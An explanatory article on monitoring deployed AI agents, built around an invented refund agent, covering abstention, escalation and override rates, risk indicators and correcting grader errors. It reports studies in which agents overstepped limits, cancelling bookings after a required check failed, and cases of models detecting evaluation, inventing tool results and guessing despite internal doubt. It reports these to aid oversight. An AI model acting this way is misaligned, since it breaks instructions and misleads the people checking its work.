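# Performance and risk indicators for deployed AI agents: "I don't know" rates, escalation rates and output distributions

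## What is being monitored, and what an indicator is

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions over several steps. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work, and some can change a database record or make a payment. Anyone who deploys an agent needs to know whether it still does its job and whether a known risk is growing, before that risk causes a loss. Three signals help: how often the agent declines to answer or act, how often work passes to a human, and how the mix of the agent's outputs changes. Much of the vocabulary for such signals comes from banking and auditing, where risk managers had to work out which numbers could help predict trouble and which only measured it afterwards.

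### One request, from user to outcome

There is no consensus on what counts as an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), instead lists common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The language model plans and picks the next step. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits, memory keeps information from earlier interactions, and tools let the agent read from other systems or change them. An agent usually also has a log and controls, such as access permissions, automatic checks and points at which a human must approve. What can go wrong depends heavily on the tools. For example, an agent with read-only access to an orders database can give a customer a wrong answer, and one that also has a payment tool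 can lose money.

Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent. The shop and all its numbers are invented. The shop sells some goods from its own stock (standard orders) and lets outside sellers offer others through its site (marketplace orders).

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent uses separate tools to look up the order and the refund policy, finds that the policy covers the case, calls the payment tool and writes a reply. The request is then complete. If the order lookup instead returns two conflicting records, or the policy does not cover the case, the agent may reply that it cannot tell whether a refund is due, and pay nothing. This is an abstention, which means that the agent says it does not know, declines, or withholds an action because it lacks grounds to go on. The request can also go to a human, which is an escalation. The customer might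 ask for a person in the first message, a fixed rule might hold any refund above a certain amount until a supervisor approves it, or the agent might hand over a case that looks like fraud.

The log of one such task, called its trace, contains the inputs, the model and tool calls, their results and the final outcome. The shop gets its indicators by counting things in traces.

In the first week that the shop uses for comparison, the agent received 10,000 requests. It completed 8,500 of them and abstained on 600 (6%), and 900 went to a human (9%). The shop treats these as exclusive outcomes, so every request has exactly one; another shop might count a case twice if the agent abstains and then hands it over. The abstentions were far from even across the two kinds of order:

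| Kind of order | Requests | Abstentions | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Marketplace | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

This week is the shop's baseline, meaning the period or dataset with which current values are compared. A percentage is hard to interpret without one. *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from the Institute of Operational Risk, a British professional body, gives the example of a manager who learns that staff turnover runs at 3% to 5% a year but cannot say whether that is acceptable without something to compare it with. The baseline is only a reference point, though, and the refund agent's first week does not show that 6% is the right rate of abstention.

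A request counts as "completed" when the agent has carried it through to an answer or an action, such as a refund, even if the result is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, partly on simulated airline customer service with refunds, booking changes and cancellations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

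### Why tests before release do not settle behaviour in use

The shop should test its agent before customers use it. IMDA recommends testing the whole workflow and not just the final reply, with many repetitions, in an environment close to the real one. It still recommends continuous monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reaches much the same view from three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It finds that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the conditions of real use. It also reports that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently with customers.

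Nobody controls what customers send, so an agent may get unfamiliar inputs, meaning requests unlike those it was built and tested on. Researchers also call these "out-of-distribution" inputs. For the refund agent, an example might be a refund request for an order paid for with a method the shop introduced last month. Sometimes new wording alone makes a request unfamiliar. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote each task in five ways that kept its meaning, much as "end my plan" rewords "cancel my subscription", and some models did noticeably worse on the rewritten versions. Surprisingly, most models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, though the test covered only some of the changes a working agent meets.

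The agent itself also changes. Its owner migrates a database or edits the instructions, and the company that supplies the language model may replace the model without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out the accountability problem that the model in a company's compliance documents may not be the one that answers its customers.

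*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) offers the broadest measurement of how often hosted models change, based on hourly queries to 189 models at 10 providers over more than four months. The method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a single next token (a word or piece of a word) in adjacent windows of 24 queries. It found changes even though it flagged only differences that were large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above their recent average. But a shift in token probabilities need not alter anything a customer would notice, and outsiders can seldom confirm what the provider did.

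Smaller tests come closer to the failures that occur in practice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran the same coding prompts on several versions of Anthropic's Claude models. One version wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in extra metadata, which can make the next program in a chain fail. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. That may be right, but one failure is weak evidence, because language models can also give different outputs to the same input when nothing has changed.

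Rabanser and colleagues measured that variation directly. They ran each task five times and, wherever the provider allowed it, switched off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, because the score measures repeatability rather than skill. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average consistency across tasks was low for every model, including recent ones that were much more accurate than their predecessors. A refund agent that passed a test once may well fail the same test later.

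One partial remedy is to replay a fixed set of old requests after every update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for routing and escalation in language-model systems, defines a simple statistic for this:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a request and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ gives it, such as answer, abstain, escalate or authorise an action. $D$ is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between one version and the next. It can detect changes that don't appear in the weekly rates. Suppose the shop replays all 10,000 requests from its baseline week after an update, and 100 of them change from completed to abstained while another 100 change from abstained to completed. The abstention rate is still 6%, but $D$ is 2%. $D$ misses changes of content within an outcome type, so a refund of ten times the right amount still counts as a completed request.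 Some of $D$ is noise, and the shop can only measure how much by running the same version twice. A replay contains only requests that the shop has already seen, so the shop has to watch live traces to see how the agent handles unfamiliar ones.

### Metrics, performance indicators and risk indicators

A metric is any quantity measured in a fixed way, such as the average length of the agent's replies. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a metric that shows how well the agent does its job, and the refund agent's completion rate of 85% is an obvious candidate. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a metric that an organisation chooses because a change in it suggests that a specific, identified risk has become more likely or more severe. If the shop is worried about paying refunds that an outside seller's terms do not allow, the number of failed lookups of sellers' terms would be a sensible KRI.

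KRIs grew out of the management of operational risk, which covers losses from error, fraud, failed systems and weak internal controls. For *Operational Risk Management* (1998), the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, interviewed about thirty major banks. Many already tracked transaction volume, turnover, settlement failures, delays and errors, but few regularly measured operational risk itself. There was also no clear statistical link between the numbers they tracked and the likelihood or size of a loss. Someone who picks an abstention rate as a KRI today faces a similar problem, and has to check whether the rate is linked to the agent's own errors and losses.

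By 2010 the term was in common use. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) is probably the clearest primary account. It was written for COSO, a joint body of five accounting, auditing and finance associations. In this account, a KRI gives an early signal of increasing exposure to risk, while a KPI mostly describes results that have already occurred. In its example of a company that sells on credit, the amount written off because customers did not pay is a KPI. The financial results of the company's 25 largest customers could serve as a KRI, since a customer in trouble this quarter may fail to pay in the next.

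Their method for finding a KRI starts from a loss and works backwards through the intermediate event to the root cause. The nearer an indicator is to the root cause, the more time managers have to act. For the refund agent, the root cause might be that an outside seller changes its returns terms. The agent's copy of the terms would then be out of date, so it would abstain more often on marketplace orders (intermediate event) and later pay refunds that the seller refuses to cover (loss). The shop could watch for changes in sellers' terms, for a rise in abstentions or, latest of all, for sellers' complaints.

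A leading indicator moves before harm occurs, while a lagging indicator counts harm after the fact. Beasley and colleagues come close to defining KRIs as leading indicators. The Institute of Operational Risk takes a more cautious view, which seems more convincing. It accepts lagging numbers as risk indicators because past losses can recur, and warns that truly leading indicators are rare. It also rejects the common practice of extending a past trend into next month and treating the result as a leading indicator. So whether a number is a KPI or a KRI depends on what someone uses it for, and whether it leads or lags depends on which harm they have in mind. A rise in the refund agent's abstention rate may come before a run of wrong refunds, but it also counts harm already done to customers who wanted an answer and did not get one.

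The draft of the Basel Committee's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk*, which the committee finalised in June 2011, distinguishes key risk indicators (KRIs), which track the main drivers of exposure to key risks, from key performance indicators (KPIs), which track the state of operational processes. It adds that a KPI may in turn reveal weaknesses and potential losses. The same number can therefore be both a KPI and a KRI. The Institute of Operational Risk gives the example of trades that a bank has agreed but not yet confirmed with the other party. For the dealers who made them, the number of unconfirmed trades is at best a KPI, because it reflects errors in their work. For the team that must settle them, it is a KRI, because an unconfirmed trade is more likely to fail at settlement.

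The refund agent's abstention rate on marketplace orders works the same way. It is a KPI for the manager who wants customers served quickly, so lower is better, but it is a KRI for the person responsible for wrongful refunds, who may find a fall as worrying as a rise. If the rate dropped from 15% to 5% with 1,000 marketplace requests a week, the agent would abstain 100 fewer times a week. It may now have better information about sellers' terms, or it may be paying out on 100 requests a week where it used to recognise that it lacked grounds. The manager's report would show an improvement in either case.

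## Which indicators to watch and how to count them

The shop has to decide what counts as an abstention, and whether abstentions are worth watching, before it can judge whether an abstention rate of 6% is good or bad. Published guidance offers little help with either decision. Rao and colleagues raised the matter with practitioners at three workshops in 2025, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", a complaint that also appears in some of the 87 papers in the review. Another said that teams calculate their metrics differently, which hinders shared monitoring tools.

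From this material Rao and colleagues drew up six categories of monitoring:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays steady across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are good
- security: whether it can withstand attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and internal rules
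- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

The refund agent's completion rate belongs under functionality, and its failed tool calls under operations. An unauthorised payment could fall under security or compliance, depending on whether somebody tricked the agent into making it. The categories are useful for finding gaps in a set of indicators, but the shop still has to choose the indicators itself.

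### Why uptime says little about quality

Ordinary software monitoring already measures uptime (the share of time the service is available), response time, and the share of API calls (requests from one program to another) that return without an error. These measures are tempting to use because they are already available. Workshop participants named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, as a major obstacle to good monitoring.

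These numbers only show that the service responded. If the refund agent looks up the wrong order, the shop can pay the wrong customer even though every call succeeded and the reply arrived within seconds.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured this gap for a Singapore coffee brand's ordering agent, using generated conversations in which the customer wrote five to nine messages. An automatic gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded check. It failed none of 220 conversations. An LLM grader, meaning a language model that labels or scores an agent's traces, noted a suspected bug in 125 of the same 220. In one batch of 100 conversations, all of which the gate had passed, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The test conversations contained more hard cases than real traffic would, so the exact proportions probably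 don't carry over to other agents.

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* reaches the same view from the operator's side. It calls response time and error rate "necessary but not sufficient" and adds the agent's choice of tools, its escalation rate and the quality of its outputs. AWS sells monitoring software, so it benefits when customers monitor more, but the coffee agent's case suggests the advice is sound.

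### A working set

The table gives a short set for an agent like the shop's. Each formula applies to a stated period, such as a week.

| Indicator | Formula | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified task completion | Requests whose outcome passes a check against records ÷ all requests | Whether the agent gets the job done | Outcomes that match the records but break the policy |
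| Abstention rate | Abstentions ÷ all requests | How often the agent lacks grounds to go on | Cases in which it guessed and should have abstained |
| Escalation rate | Escalated requests ÷ all requests | Load on staff, and work beyond the agent's remit | Whether a human was needed, and cases that should have reached one |
| Override rate | Reviewed actions that a human rejects or changes ÷ all reviewed actions | Disagreement between agent and reviewers | Errors that reviewers approve, and actions nobody reviews |
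| Audited error rate | Wrong outcomes in a random sample of completed requests ÷ sample size | Errors that nobody noticed at the time | Rare errors, and errors that auditors overlook |
| Tool failures and retries | Failed tool calls ÷ all tool calls; repeated calls ÷ all requests | Broken connections and loops | Calls that succeed but return wrong data |
| Blocked and unauthorised actions | Actions that a control stops ÷ attempted actions; forbidden actions that go through ÷ executed actions | How often the agent reaches its limits, and how often the limits fail | Harmful actions that the rules allow |
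| Cost per completed task | Spending on all requests ÷ verified completed requests | Waste from failures and loops | Losses from wrong outcomes |
| Time per completed task | Median and 95th percentile of time from first message to verified completion | Typical and slow service | Time spent on requests that failed |

Verified completion is the most useful of these indicators and the hardest to get. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that keep watch over long periods, verifies tasks in which the agent must act by querying the database to check that it ended up in the right state, whatever the agent reported. The shop can do much the same by checking that its payment records show one refund, for the right order and the right amount. It still needs people to audit a sample, because no query can establish that the kettle really was broken or that the agent read the policy correctly.

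Auditors also miss defects. When two people independently labelled 80 of the coffee agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on 8 conversations, and in 7 of them one person caught a real defect that the other missed. An audited error rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

Unauthorised actions call for a mixture of methods. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect agreed limits while they pursue a goal, first counts the violations that a program can prove and then has an LLM grader look for others among the remaining cases. If $m$ is the share with a proven violation and $q$ is the share of the rest that the grader flags, the combined estimate is

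$$m + (1-m)q$$

The grader in that study flagged too much, so the paper also reports $m$ alone as a lower bound. At the shop, a program can find every refund above the agent's limit, but finding refunds that customers talked the agent into would take a grader or a person.

The most important choice in measuring cost is what to include. Suppose the model and tools cost the shop $1,000 in its baseline week, or 10 cents a request, and that all 8,500 completed requests pass verification. The cost per completed request is then about 12 cents, because the $1,000 also covers the other 1,500 requests. If each of the 900 escalated requests also took $4 of staff time, the figure rises to 54 cents. Rao and colleagues list such indirect costs as a gap in current monitoring. An average can also hide a few tasks with runaway costs, so *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), on software development with agents,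 proposes dividing the 95th percentile of cost (the level that only the most expensive 5% of tasks exceed) by the median.

Time per completed task can also mislead because it leaves out failed runs, so the shop should report their duration separately. *ClawBench* (2026) ran eight agents on 153 everyday online tasks with a 30-minute limit. With the model GLM-5, successful runs took 1,089 seconds and failed runs took 1,829, and almost half of all runs hit the limit. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed runs were shorter, at 540 seconds against 698 for successful runs.

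### Counting rules that change the rate

The same week of traces can give different abstention rates depending on the unit counted. Suppose the shop's 10,000 baseline requests came in 8,000 sessions and took 40,000 turns, where a turn is one customer message and the agent's reply. The 600 abstentions are 6% of requests but 1.5% of turns. If they were spread across 560 sessions, 7% of sessions contained at least one abstention. The shop counts by request because each request needs one decision about a refund. A rate per turn would fall whenever conversations got longer, even if the agent abstained on the same share of requests.

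Clarifying questions need a rule as well. An agent that asks "Which of your two orders do you mean?" lacks information but hasn't given up, so it makes more sense to treat the question as a step within the request and wait for the outcome. If the agent asked such a question in 500 of the requests that it went on to complete, counting each as an abstention would raise the abstention rate from 6% to 11%. The shop can still count clarifying questions separately, since a rise may mean that customers are sending vaguer requests or that an order lookup has stopped working.

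Some customers never answer the question. Suppose in a later week 500 of 10,000 requests end this way and the agent abstains on 600. The abstention rate is 6% with the abandoned requests in the denominator and 6.3% without them. The difference is small, but dropping these requests also removes customers who may have left because the agent didn't help them. Adding a fourth outcome, "abandoned", keeps them in the report. The shop also has to set a waiting time, such as 48 hours, after which a request with no reply from the customer counts as abandoned.

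Repeat contacts have the opposite effect and can raise the abstention rate. A customer who gets an abstention on Monday may ask about the same order again on Tuesday. If 200 of the 600 baseline abstentions were second attempts, the shop had 9,800 separate cases and abstained on 400 of them, or 4.1%. Both rates are valid, but 6% describes the agent's workload, while 4.1% is the share of customers' problems it could not resolve. Repeat contacts are also an easy way to check completion, because a customer who writes again about a "completed" refund may never have received it.

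The most important rule is to count policy refusals separately from abstentions due to lack of knowledge. "Your return window closed last week, so I can't refund this" is an answer, and if the policy does say so, the agent has completed the request. "I can't tell whether a refund is due" is an abstention. Both contain "can't", so a careless count would merge them. If the shop shortened its return window and 300 more customers a week correctly heard that they were too late, a merged rate would rise by three percentage points even though the agent was no less able to answer questions. Better data may reduce abstentions, but only a change of policy should reduce correct refusals. Refusals to do something improper, such as revealing another customer's address, should have their own category because a rise could indicate attempted misuse.

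Such rules can change an escalation rate considerably. *Beyond Code Generation* defines its "human escalation rate" as the share of agent-started tasks that need clarification, an override or manual completion. If the shop adopted that definition and included customers' clarifications, the 500 clarifying questions alone would raise its escalation rate from 9% to 14%. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix people and agents, uses escalation rates of 1% to 3%, taken from usage data on software agents. Those lower rates don't show that the refund agent escalates too much, because the work is different and the definitions probably are as well. The shop's own baseline is a better comparison, provided it recomputes the baseline whenever it changes a rule.

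### Finding abstentions in the traces

The simplest method is to search replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "I'm unable to". This would wrongly count "I don't know how the courier managed that, but your refund is on its way" as an abstention and miss "It may be best to ask the seller". A new model version that phrases its abstentions differently could also halve the count while abstaining just as often. Phrase matching is good enough for a first look at old traces, but a poor basis for comparing one month with the next.

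A structured reason code is more dependable. The agent has to close each request with one entry from a fixed list, such as "completed", "information missing", "records conflict", "refused under policy" or "customer asked for a person". The codes are easy to count, and they separate refusals from lack of knowledge without extra work. But the model picks the code and may pick the wrong one. An agent that guesses will usually record "completed", so the codes are least informative about the cases that worry the shop most. The list also needs an "other" entry, and more frequent use of it may be an early sign of a kind of request that nobody planned for.

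An LLM grader can read the whole trace and handle wording that no list of phrases would cover. But grading each trace costs money, and the grader makes errors and is limited by the categories it is given. The coffee agent's grader had only three: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It wrote 114 notes describing faults in the order confirmation or the shopping cart, often correctly, but it had no category for these faults and scored 113 of those conversations under brand voice.

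The three methods work best together. The shop can require a reason code on every request, use a grader to check the codes, and have people check a sample of the grader's labels.

The model writes both the reply and the reason code, so neither proves what happened. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "tool hallucination" for an agent that calls a function that does not exist or invents a tool's result. Zhang and colleagues found invented prices and totals, and items in the cart that did not belong there. Catching a wrong total requires comparing the figure in the reply with the cart that the tool returned, which the grader did not do.

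For the refund agent, three mismatches matter most:

| The reply | The tool record | Count from text alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your refund is on its way" | No successful payment call | Completed | The customer got nothing |
| "I can't tell whether a refund is due" | A payment went through earlier in the task | Abstained | The shop paid without grounds |
| "I've passed this to a colleague" | No case in the staff queue | Escalated | Nobody is handling the request |

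A short program can find all three without a grader by matching request numbers across the reply, the tool calls and the shop's own records. The shop should determine the outcome from records of actions, and use the reply only where the agent took no action. The final check has to use the payment records, because the bank can reject a transfer even after a successful payment call.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

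A grader that is right most of the time can still give a misleading abstention rate. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of true abstentions it labels as abstentions, and specificity is the share of other requests it correctly leaves unlabelled.

Suppose the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. In the baseline week, it correctly labels 540 of the 600 abstentions and mislabels 2% of the other 9,400 requests as abstentions, which adds 188. The total is 728, so the measured rate is 7.28%, although the true rate is 6%. The false labels outnumber the 60 missed abstentions because ordinary requests are so much more common.

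If $\theta$ is the true rate, $p$ the observed rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.0728 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0528}{0.88} = 0.06$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The example's error rates are realistic for a good grader. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% for a model that judged whether points from different peer reviews were similar.

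Grader error also distorts changes in the abstention rate. If the true rate doubled from 6% to 12%, the measured rate would rise from 7.28% to 12.56%, an increase of 5.28 points instead of 6. The uncorrected figure therefore overstates the baseline and understates the change. Changes in the grader itself are more dangerous. If an update lowered its specificity from 98% to 96%, the measured rate would rise from 7.28% to 9.16% even though the agent's behavior hadn't changed.

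The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the same traces, and those estimates are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests the grader labelled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of true abstentions and other requests that people labelled. At a true rate of 6%, the term for specificity weighs over 50 times as much as the term for sensitivity when $m_0$ and $m_1$ are equal, so people should label many more of the other requests than abstentions. With 100 of each, the 95% confidence interval, including Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, runs from 1.2% to 8.6%, which is too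 wide to be much use. With 1,000 other requests and 100 abstentions, it narrows to between 4.8% and 7.2%.

The formula does not work in every case. If the shop's grader reported no abstentions at all, the corrected rate would be about −2.3%, which is impossible. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with the coffee agent's gate, which flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the defects that people had found. They also warn that sensitivity and the observed rate must use the same unit, so a sensitivity measured per session cannot correct a rate per request.

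The correction is also less reliable when the grader is weak. Its denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is 0.88 in the example, but as it approaches zero, the correction magnifies every small error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that the denominator was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for another when a grader marked their answers to biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models' biology results gave high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

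Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true rate changes over time, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's result suggests that they may change when the model behind the agent does. They may also fall when customers send unfamiliar requests, because these can be unfamiliar to the grader too. The shop should therefore label fresh traces after any change to the agent's model or the grader, and whenever the mix of requests shifts noticeably. Fiedler also tested an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by comparing the grader's rate on that sample with its rate on all requests. PPI++ performed better in simulations with poor graders, but it generally needs labels for the specific model under test.

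### What to log, and what it costs

All of this depends on what the traces contain. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for monitoring software, is developing a format for language models and agents. It divides a trace into spans, each recording one operation. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls and tool calls, with fields for the error type and the number of tokens. It also has separate fields for the model the shop requested and the model that produced the response, which may help the shop notice that a model was replaced, if the provider reports it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's version. Both documents include a conversation identifier, so the shop can count by session. It would need to add the order number to link repeat contacts.

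Neither document lists a field for an abstention, an escalation or an override, so the shop would have to add its own reason codes. The format is also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. Field names can still change, and a dashboard that searches for an old name may show zero tool failures because it finds no data. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle with fragmented logging, which the shop would face if only its payment provider recorded rejected transfers.

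By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, customers' messages and the model's replies because they are often large and sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, the shop could measure tool failures, tokens and time, but it could not grade a reply or compare it with a tool's result. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the trace. Engineers can then see that a payment call failed without reading the customer's message.

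Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. They recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, and privacy rules, set from the start, on what the log contains, who can read it and how long it is kept. They cite Anthropic, which cut the extra computation its safety classifiers required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

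Sampling saves money but limits what the shop can see. Srikumar and Nguyen mention network monitoring that records one packet in 1,000. At that rate the shop would keep ten traces a week and would expect less than one abstention among them. The shop would do better to store a short record of every request, with its outcome, reason code and tool results, and to keep full conversations only for a sample.

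If the sample over-represents risky requests, the shop has to correct for that when it calculates rates. Suppose it keeps all 1,000 marketplace traces from the baseline week and a random tenth of the 9,000 standard ones. The sample holds 1,900 traces, including about 195 abstentions (150 marketplace and 45 standard), so the raw rate is 10.3%. Counting each standard trace ten times gives 600 abstentions in 10,000 requests, or 6%.

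## How an agent comes to say "I don't know"

The 600 abstentions in the shop's baseline week all count the same, but quite different causes can produce them:

- The language model learned in training to decline certain kinds of question.
- The shop's instructions tell the agent to pay nothing unless the policy clearly covers the case.
- A program estimates the chance that the agent's decision is right and stops it below a set threshold.
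- A lookup fails, and the agent has no order record or seller's terms to work from.
- A separate check blocks the proposed payment, whatever the agent's own model wrote.

The right fix depends on why the agent abstains. If a broken lookup causes most abstentions, the shop should fix the lookup, because looser instructions would only lead the agent to pay without a record.

A failed lookup ends in an abstention only if the model's training or instructions make it stop, and often they don't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, told agents to cancel a travel booking only if a check on the traveller succeeded, and then made the checking tool return a server error. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It read the traveller's account record instead, treated that as a check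 and cancelled. Only two of the seven models in this example stopped.

### Familiar names and the default refusal

Some abstentions begin inside the language model, before the agent uses any tool. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) summarises research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It describes them in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. In a conversation with a user, features for "can't answer the question" are active by default. When the question concerns a familiar name, "known entity" features suppress them, and the model answers.

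This can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When the researchers asked for a paper by a well-known AI scientist, the model named a famous paper by other people. The researchers attribute the error to the name switching off the default refusal even though the model had no correct title to recall.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) found a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate directions that people can often interpret. Some directions corresponded to names the model could recall facts about, and others to names it could not. Adjusting these directions could make the model refuse questions about people in the first group, or invent details about people in the second.

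The mechanism seems to detect familiarity, which is different from having the right answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up on a small Google model, includes a case where the model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic. The same kind of adjustment still works in this case, even though the model's answer is wrong.

The refund agent could make this kind of error when a well-known outside seller has just changed its returns terms. The model may have seen the seller's name thousands of times in training and state the old terms, yet abstain when asked about an obscure seller. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments tested how fairly small models recall facts without tools, and an agent that looks up the terms depends less on recall. But it is a reason for the shop not to treat a low abstention rate on well-known sellers as proof that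 the agent has their terms right.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. Plausible falsehoods like these are usually called hallucinations, and the paper explains them in two steps.

A model first learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once in the text, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays after this stage.

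Later training should teach the model to decline such questions, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, a guess scores $p$ points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small $p$ is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scoring guide may still rank an honest abstention below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. Search tools do not remove the incentive, because guessing still gives a higher average score when the search finds nothing.

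Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the test's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. They want this scoring in the established benchmarks, because one more hallucination test would carry little weight against many tests that reward guessing.

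The arithmetic is right, but it describes the best strategy for a test-taker and does not measure how much of a real model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Other papers accept the argument and add other causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks penalise abstention, and adds that the reward models and LLM graders used in training can favour confident, detailed answers over accurate ones. Alongside grading, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites human raters' preference for responses that agree with them, which also feeds into training, and a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs.

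If these accounts are right, better scoring would reduce guessing but not end it. The proof still leaves room for abstention. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always replied "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, though it would be useless.

The best evidence here that training itself affects abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions had no known answer, some rested on a false premise, and others lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. An LLM grader, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether each response was an abstention.

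Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning were worse. Two of them abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science questions. They often invented details missing from the question. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

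Kirichenko and colleagues also measured abstention across the training of Tülu 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage. The earlier stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those that lacked necessary context. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. We would expect this drop if the grading argument is right, but results from one family of models aren't enough to confirm it.

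Reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt in their working and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that the models it tested had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable but did not abstain. The refund agent can therefore reply confidently after doubtful reasoning, so it may be worth having the grader check the full trace for doubt when the shop's provider makes the reasoning available.

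*AbstentionBench* tested models from the generation of GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models abstain.

### When an abstention is worth its cost

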